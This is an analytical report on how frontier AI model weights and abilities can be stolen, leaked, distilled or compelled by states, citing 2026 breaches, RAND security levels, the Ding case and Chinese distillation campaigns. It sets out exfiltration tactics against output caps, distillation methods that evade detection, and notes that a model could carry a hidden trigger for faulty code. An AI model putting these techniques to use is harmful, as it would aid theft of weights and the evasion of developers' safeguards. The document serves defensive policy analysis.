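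In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had offered to only about 40 organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating a report that they had got in through a contractor's systems (Fortune, 2026). One security executive thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at those organisations probably had access. The outsiders were reportedly using the hosted model, not a copy of its weights. They still had access when Fortune reported this, but Anthropic could cut them off once it found the route they were using. Meta cannot do this to people who have copies of the Llama files leaked in 2023.

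Weights can also leak from companies that run models for others. In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks AI, an American company with more than 10,000 customers, and used its internal credentials to reach customer accounts. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of these accounts. An incomplete model is probably worth much less than a finished one. On 24 October intruders also reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that Fireworks attributed the first breach to a group that wanted money.

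The delay in discovering the loss may matter more than the value of the files. Fireworks noticed the first breach on 6 October and initially told customers that it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*. It corrected that statement on 9 November. An intruder with a finished model would have had about a month to copy it elsewhere before its owner knew there was anything to recall.

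## Theft of weights by a state

A state can also try to steal a model from a developer that has never given it a copy. The Llama and Miqu leaks needed no break-in, because Meta and Mistral had already sent the files to outsiders. The weights of a closed model are harder to get, but if a state steals them, its outside option (what it can get without a deal with the developer) includes the model itself.

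### When theft replaces compliance

Stealing a model's weights can replace the developer's compliance only if the state wants to run the model itself. The theft doesn't make the developer train a special version or send engineers to help.

A foreign rival usually has the most to gain from stealing weights. It has no legal authority over the developer, and export rules or the developer's own policy may prevent it from buying access openly. It can buy access through intermediaries, train its own model on the developer's answers (distillation), or make do with an open-weight model. Theft becomes more attractive as these alternatives get worse. Anthropic made this point in its August 2026 risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to use a model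 without its safeguards, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

A developer's home government usually has easier options than stealing a model's weights. It can buy the model, threaten to take its business elsewhere or use its legal powers. It will probably also want the developer's help with later versions, which it would risk losing if it were caught breaking into the company. Theft could become more attractive if the developer refused every offer and the courts blocked an order. A home government may also find theft easier than a foreign government would. RAND warns that developers will have a significantly harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil.

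A state that steals weights also never has to negotiate or accept the developer's usage policy, and it can try to remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning. The makers of ChatBIT adapted Llama for military use without asking Meta, and a state could do the same with a stolen copy of a closed model.

Theft makes most sense for a state that wants the model for its own staff, cannot get it on acceptable terms, and has the chips and engineers to run it. The stolen version also has to stay useful long enough to justify the effort.

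### RAND's attackers and security levels

In a 2024 study, RAND researchers tried to give developers and governments a common way to describe how well a company protects its weights. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers by resources and skill into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Attackers in each class can do everything those in lower classes can. The researchers defined five security levels to match, so a system at SL3 can probably stop attackers up to OC3.

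| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
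| SL4 | State-backed attackers below the SL5 standard (OC4) | An intelligence agency for which the developer is one target among many |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | A leading cyber power that has made the developer a main target |

The study lists 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary computer crime, such as exploiting outdated software, using stolen login details or finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection. Others go through a supplier, a bribed employee or someone the attacker has placed in the company. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover.

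Experts estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 attacks against an average technology company. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest security level where the matching attackers scored above 1. Eight of the attacks were probably infeasible for attacker classes OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A developer can therefore meet the SL3 standard in full and still have no specific defence against some methods that states use.

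The first two levels are largely good general practice. At SL1, a company controls who has access to sensitive files and relies on standard commercial security products. At SL2, it also keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them whenever they move and tracks every copy. At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker may already be inside. Staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and the company runs a programme to detect disloyal employees. Against the strongest attackers, RAND suggests isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data and hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights.

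In 2024 RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. But developers rely on that connection to make money, since most customers reach a model over the internet.

The ratings for states are less certain than those for criminals. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the top two classes, and RAND thought it might have underestimated states. Several national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also have far more people and money than a company's usual opponents. RAND cites a remark by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and also cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in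 2020.

### How well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at" SL3.

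Anthropic disputed how the assessments were made, saying that RAND had no access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because outsiders can't see a company's secret defences, although they can't see all its weaknesses either. A single rating can also hide differences within a company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to the developers, not to particular models. RAND's framework covers five settings, including research, public access over a network and installation at another organisation, and the same weights may be safer in one than in another.

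Anthropic's objection has less bearing on whether a state could break in, because the company had largely conceded that point in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's current protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It lists as out of scope "sophisticated insiders" and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Faisal reports that Anthropic said no frontier developer, itself included, met the standard of protecting against these attackers, and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

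Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale that differs from RAND's SL3. The two cover many of the same attackers, but RAND's level also requires a defence against insiders. Anthropic's exception for sophisticated insiders may be one reason reviewers placed ASL-3 slightly below SL3.

A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a slightly more generous estimate, guessing that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work. Even on that estimate, none of them could count on stopping a determined state. An attack on a company below SL4 can still fail, however, because the levels describe only what a company can probably stop.

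AI may make RAND's classes out of date, because attackers can now do more with fewer people. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model. They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). If three people can break in with a commercial model, a state agency with hundreds of specialists presumably can too, although getting into one of a company's systems is a long way from copying its weights.

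### Limits on outgoing data

Weight files are large, which gives developers a defence that doesn't work for most secrets. They can cap how much data leaves the network that holds the weights. Anthropic lists such a cap among ten controls in its risk report, along with approval by two people for access to weights and a list of the only programs allowed to run. The public version leaves out caveats about six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell how strict the cap is. With a hypothetical limit, the time needed to steal a file is:

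days needed = file size ÷ daily limit

At 10 GB a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy out a 1 TB file, instead of a couple of hours. A model the size of Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, would take 156 days. If someone notices the 1 TB transfer on day 60 and closes the connection, the thief has 60% of the file, which probably won't work as a model.

The limit leaves room for ordinary use because text takes up little space. A token is about 4 bytes of English, so 10 GB can carry about 2.5 billion tokens of answers. A large commercial service may need more. At a trillion tokens a day, it would send out about 4 TB, and a 1 TB weight file disguised as answers could leave in six hours. A busy developer therefore has to set a low limit for each group of machines that holds the weights, rather than one generous limit for the whole company, and check that the output really consists of answers.

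A cap mainly gives the developer time, which helps only if someone is watching for a theft. RAND reports that most campaigns by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, much longer than 100 days. A patient thief could stay below the cap and still finish, though the model would be more than three months older by then. Storing the model at half the precision would halve the data to move and cut the 100 days to 50, with some loss of quality.

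Some routes avoid the cap. An employee could carry out a storage device, soldiers could take the servers, and an intruder could find another copy at a cloud company or a customer with looser limits. Someone could also bribe or threaten an administrator into raising the limit. Caps do little to protect anything small. RAND points out that a model's architecture is much easier to steal than its weights, since an engineer can remember it. The same is true of many training techniques. Distillation also gets around the cap, because the copier needs only the model's answers, which the developer already sends out.

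### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented recent theft of AI secrets shows that a valuable theft can involve very little data. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Information Age's *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets*. In December 2023, two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. As plain text, 2,000 pages would be about 6 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the hypothetical 10 GB daily limit.

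The documents described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models, and some of the material covered Google's chip designs. Prosecutors said Ding began copying while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His lawyer argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

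In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice presented the verdict as a case of theft for China's benefit in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. But in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft convictions. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

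On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

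The courts have confirmed that Ding stole AI trade secrets, but not that he stole them for a state. The secrets were not weights, so someone with Google's documents would still have to build the data centre and train a model. The case is better evidence of what insiders can steal. If a feeble and disorganised thief could copy Google's documents for almost a year, a foreign agency with a well-trained recruit could probably do at least as well. Weights would be harder to steal because they are much larger and developers guard them more closely.

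### Evidence of theft of frontier weights

There is no confirmed case of a state stealing frontier weights. In 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, referring to the Llama and Miqu leaks.

Nobody took model weights in Anthropic's April 2026 incident either. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is probably the same break-in that gave outsiders access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, and no customer data was taken.

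The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no state has stolen weights. A careful thief leaves few traces, and a developer that discovers a theft may prefer not to tell its customers and investors. If most advanced state attacks stay secret, as RAND's interviewees said, a theft of weights could too. Reporting rules would make a lack of reported thefts stronger evidence that none had occurred, although a company can only report a theft it has noticed. In a policy proposal in June, Anthropic (2026) included the unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights in its definition of a critical safety incident.

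### What theft costs the thief

Discovery is a serious setback for a state because it can ruin more than one operation. States reuse hacking tools and secret software flaws, as RAND notes, so a developer that finds and publishes them may also protect other targets. An agency might also have to give up a recruit it spent years placing. A state may therefore prefer to target an older or less guarded model rather than the newest one.

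The need for secrecy also limits what the state can do with the copy. It can use the model quietly and refuse a bad offer from the developer, but it can't explain why it no longer needs a deal without admitting the theft. If it gives the model to thousands of officials, one of them may reveal the theft. Threatening to steal the weights is a poor bargaining tactic because it gives the developer a reason to improve its security before the state acts.

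Retaliation is easier against companies than against governments. Lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the thief or the beneficiary is abroad, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The US therefore passed the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which allows sanctions on foreigners involved in stealing trade secrets. It first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen cyber tools, his company Matrix and a related company in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

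Sanctions like these can hurt a commercial firm that needs foreign customers or banks, but they probably matter little to an intelligence agency, which has neither. To deter a state, the victim's government would have to threaten something the state cares about, such as its supply of chips or a wider trade agreement. That government may be reluctant to do so over one company's stolen weights, especially if it isn't certain who took them. A state that already faces heavy restrictions also has less to lose from new ones.

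Running the stolen model is comparatively cheap if the chips are available. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, 10,000 officials who each used 100,000 tokens a day would cost at most $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, far less than training a frontier model. But a state with enough money may still be unable to buy the chips. US restrictions limit China's access to advanced GPUs, while Chinese companies look for domestic alternatives, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A state with too few chips would have to take some from its own developers, and the stolen model may run poorly on domestic chips.

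A thief must also consider whether the stolen file is genuine. At SL3, RAND recommends honeypots, which are false targets that alert a company when an intruder touches them. A developer could, for example, leave a weaker model where intruders are likely to look. The thief could detect a crude substitution by sending the same questions to the stolen copy and the developer's public service, then comparing the answers.

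A state that steals a model's weights would find it hard to rule out hidden behaviour. For instance, someone could train a model to behave normally until it meets a rare phrase and then write faulty code, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that phrase. The doubt matters even if the developer did no such thing, because the state can't ask. A state that uses the copy to summarise foreign newspapers can accept this risk, but it would want much more testing before letting the copy write software for its weapons or manage its networks.

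### Stronger security and slower research

The case for stronger security is that the loss of weights is permanent and could harm people who have no say in how a developer protects its models. A company will spend enough to protect its own profits, but it has less reason to spend money preventing the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks that developers' spending on security does not match what they say about the dangers of AI, and that they could do much more and should be required to.

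Many of the first steps RAND recommended in 2024 are conventional, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outside experts to simulate attacks. RAND thought developers could do most of this within about a year if they made it a priority. If the December ratings are right, OpenAI and Anthropic may still not have finished more than two years later.

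Protecting weights from theft gets in the way of research. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of work on the problem, says that developers' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development. Researchers want to copy models between machines, try new software and inspect the weights when something goes wrong, and getting approval each time takes time. If 200 researchers each lose half an hour of an eight-hour day to security procedures, they lose 100 hours in total, or about 6% of their working time. A fully isolated network could slow research far more, because people couldn't use outside tools or easily move work to another data centre.

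Slower research also hurts a developer in disputes with states, because its newer models help make a stolen copy of an older one less attractive. A company that protects its current model at the expense of the next one may therefore lose some of the advantage it is trying to defend. Developers can reduce this conflict between security and research by putting the strictest controls on the few tasks that require the whole weight file, while letting most staff query the model through software that can't release the weights.

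How much protection is worth paying for also depends on what a thief could get elsewhere. RAND advises developers to consider whether comparable abilities are already available by other means. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes GLM 5.3, which is not under Anthropic's access restrictions, as being as capable as Claude Mythos 5. If that is right, a state gains little by stealing Mythos 5. But this is one person's opinion, and a developer can't assume that rivals will always offer an equally capable model.

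Better security may also make a developer more dependent on its home government. RAND's study focuses on what companies can do themselves, but notes that governments can help. Intelligence agencies know more than any company about how other states attack, and could help screen staff or test defences. A developer that needs this help to reach SL4 or SL5 gives the government something else to withhold in a dispute. It may also have to show the agencies how it protects the weights, which would help that government if it later tried to take a copy.

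## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

A developer can keep its weight file safe and still lose much of the model's value. Customers pay for the model's answers, and anyone who collects enough of them can use them to train another model. This is called distillation, and the two models are called the teacher and the student. Frontier developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute between the US and China is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

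### How distillation works

The copier first chooses which abilities to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), an account of three campaigns against Claude, lists reasoning, coding, data analysis and the use of software tools among the targets.

The copier then writes a large number of questions that require those abilities, varied enough that the student learns a skill and doesn't just memorise answers, and sends them to the model. For hard problems, the working is often more useful than the final answer, so copiers try to obtain the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem.

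Many of the answers will be wrong, repetitive or refusals, so the copier filters those out. The copier can run any code in the answers to see whether it works, and have a model grade answers that are harder to check. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, used Claude itself to score and filter training data, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

Next comes training, usually by fine-tuning a model the copier already has. The computer adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's answer more probable:

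error for one token = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If p is 10%, the error is about 2.3. When training raises p to 50%, the error falls to about 0.7. The teacher can also score answers the student writes, and training then reinforces the ones that scored well. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

Finally, the copier tests the student on new questions and compares its scores with those from before training. If the student still writes poor code, the copier collects more answers about code from the original model.

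### What the student learns and what it doesn't

The student model is an imitation of the teacher because the copier never sees the teacher's weights. Many different sets of weights could produce the same answers, and the student may have a different architecture or number of parameters. The student also needs to be fairly capable before distillation starts, so someone has already paid to train it.

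Training on another model's answers may not improve abilities that the copier didn't ask about, but some improvements carry over to other subjects. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the answers it was trained on contain little about either subject. A model that has learned to reason better can apply that skill to topics it already knows something about.

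Most of a model's safeguards don't carry over to a copy trained on its answers, because the developer's detection software isn't copied and the copier has a strong incentive to remove refusals from the training data.

How closely a student model matches its teacher is less clear. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he said these models cannot replicate the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Both claims could be true if student models do well on popular tests but worse on unusual tasks.

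A government may accept a somewhat weaker model if a domestic developer controls it. That developer has the weights and knows how it trained them, so it can support and improve the model, and no American company can switch the model off. If the developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, other governments can use them too.

### The US advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from versions of Claude,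 GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

The agencies wrote that the companies had done this "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of accusing Beijing of ordering or paying for the campaigns. The distinction matters more for blame than for leverage, because a state can benefit from a better domestic model even if it did not ask for one.

Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile with release dates and with Anthropic's account. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models or merged several campaigns into one list. They also wrote that Moonshot AI took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic said in its own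 report that month that the requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude went mostly to Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai, which gave up. These discrepancies are a reason to be careful with claims about which model trained which, but they don't refute the main allegation.

China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and its spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions. Stan (2026) noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry had not addressed any of the allegations about particular companies, and that no company was known to have done so either.

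### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. In February 2026 it said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the allegations.

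In a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Euronext (2026) reported that the operators had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic described campaigns by seven companies and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
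|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. The Alibaba total overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added together. Part of the increase since February may come from better detection.

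These counts come from one company, Anthropic, which has used them to argue for policies it wants. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to limit China's access to computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that American developers can share information about distillation, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). But other developers have reported the same problem. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare.

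### Distillation compared with stealing weights

| | Distillation | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Paying for answers and training a student | Getting past the developer's security, then only inference |
| Fidelity | Partial, and best in the areas the copier targeted | Exact |
| Detectability | The developer receives every query but has to recognise the pattern | May go unnoticed for years |
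| Continued access | Needed for each new round of copying | Not needed for the stolen version |

The answers can be cheap. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, the total would be about $3 million. Longer exchanges would cost more, but the US agencies say that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. Even several times that total would be far less than the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. But the copier must also pay to train the student model and needs engineers who can do it. A state without a capable AI developer might therefore get more from a stolen weights file, provided it had the chips to run it.

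Distillation is easier to detect because the copier has to send its questions to the developer, though spreading them over many accounts helps to hide them. Accounts in the campaign described in the June letter averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which could pass for ordinary use. Anthropic reported a later peak of nearly 3 million exchanges in one day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of up to about 850 per account, which would be much harder to mistake for one person typing. Anthropic looks for coordinated activity across accounts and tries to trace it to an organisation. In February it said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers.

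Covert access can also expose a state's own secrets to the developer. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the PLA, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek also forwarded requests that contained live login details for a Russian government database. The users presumably did not know that an American company could see their work. Someone who runs a stolen copy of the model on their own machines avoids this risk.

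A developer that discovers distillation can't take back the answers, and closing the accounts may not stop the campaign for long. After Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. But a copier that permanently loses access, like the holder of a stolen file, can't get the next model. MiniMax clearly valued new versions. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

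Distillation also differs legally from taking the weights themselves. Osmonbekov (2026) noted that US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Distillation usually breaches the developer's terms of use, but Henderson and Lemley doubted that many such terms are enforceable. A developer may have a stronger case where stolen credit cards and login details were used, as Anthropic alleges happened with some of the accounts.

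### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. In February, Anthropic made the more modest claim that the companies' advances depended "in significant part" on American models.

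There is good reason to think distillation helps. The Chinese companies went to considerable trouble to keep doing it, and Anthropic found in its own research that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected could bring significant gains. This evidence doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained. Measuring that would require training the same student model with and without the American models' answers, and only the Chinese companies have what they would need to do it.

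*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when US officials in July accused Moonshot AI of copying, several researchers replied that there was no evidence, and some highlighted Kimi K3's technical innovations. The agencies' advisory and Anthropic's September report have since weakened the claim that there was no evidence. K3's unusual architecture is still evidence of Moonshot's own engineering, since nobody could have learned it just by reading Claude's answers, but a company can design its own architecture and still train the model on someone else's answers.

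The timing of China's progress also counts against the strongest version of the claim. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by a US think tank, measures the gap between the best American and Chinese models with an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or around the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened during them. However, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without the later campaigns. SCSP says that the convergence doesn't prove distillation caused it, and recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains.

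Other accounts leave the size of the effect open. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure distillation's role across China's AI sector. According to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026), a Reuters review in November found Chinese developers training smaller models on the output of American models, but it is uncertain how common this is. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, call the influence plausibly significant and think distillation deserves attention partly because it is relatively easy to fix. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes borrowing in the other direction, with prominent American developers building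 products on Chinese open-weight models.

The answer affects how much a developer could achieve by cutting off access. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, stopping it would slow the next Chinese models considerably. If it mainly saves time and money, they would arrive later or cost more. Chan quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". This would follow only if they did nothing else, because a student model can improve beyond its teacher through further training, especially in areas like mathematics and coding where a computer can check the answers.

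### Why a developer must restrict customers and resellers

Selling access to a model gives buyers a chance to copy its abilities. A developer that wants to deny those abilities to a state therefore has to refuse that state's orders and also know who is behind each account, including the customers of any company that resells its model. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had set up a shell company that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the exchanges. A ban on Chinese customers doesn't prevent copying if a reseller elsewhere keeps the answers and sells them.

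Developers can make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning, and the US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. But if the developer suspects the wrong account, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing why. Identity checks will also drive some honest customers to competitors that ask fewer questions.

Copiers can also switch to other models. Z.ai gave up on copying Fable's cyber abilities after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. One developer's restrictions may therefore achieve little unless its competitors adopt similar ones.

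The surest defence is to give very few customers access to a model. Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the public. But a developer that restricts its best model this tightly gives up most of the model's potential income.

A government that is already a customer can save the answers it receives during ordinary work, which would give it a training set closely matched to its needs. If the developer later ends the contract, the government could use that set to fine-tune an open-weight model. That model would probably be worse than the developer's, but it might be good enough for routine tasks. The developer could forbid this in the contract, though it would struggle to check compliance on systems it can't inspect.

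## Legal powers to take weights or stop them from being shared

A government with legal authority over a developer can order it to supply a model, which avoids the need to steal the model or train an imitation. It can also forbid the developer to supply anyone else. In February 2026 the US government threatened to use a Korean War-era law to compel Anthropic to supply its models, and in June it used export controls to block two of the company's newest models.

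### What the Defense Production Act allows

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) if it refused. Anthropic did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The next day, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out what the Act might allow (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

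Hegseth probably had in mind the powers in Title I of the Act. The government can put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers, and it does this regularly, including for software. With Anthropic, this would put the military's requests to Claude at the front of the queue. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID pandemic, but has seldom used it otherwise, so its exact limits are unclear.

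President Biden had already applied the DPA to AI, but much more mildly. His 2023 executive order, since rescinded, used the act's separate power to collect information. It required developers of powerful models to report who owned and held the weights and how they protected them, as Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. The order makes it harder to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all, but requiring developers to report on their weights is a much weaker demand than requiring them to hand the weights over.

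According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I also requires the president to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Model weights fit these conditions badly because making a copy for the army doesn't leave less for anyone else, although the chips that run the model are scarce. The government could reply that these findings concern rationing across a whole market and don't apply to an order to one company.

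Most of the Act's powers will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. They were due to expire on 30 September, but a stopgap funding measure extended them (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The measure became law on 2 September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). A lapse is quite possible, since the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

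A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The limit might not restrain a president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

### Supplying the existing model without usage limits

In February the Pentagon most likely wanted an unmodified Claude without Anthropic's usage policy. It had agreed to that policy, but in January Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

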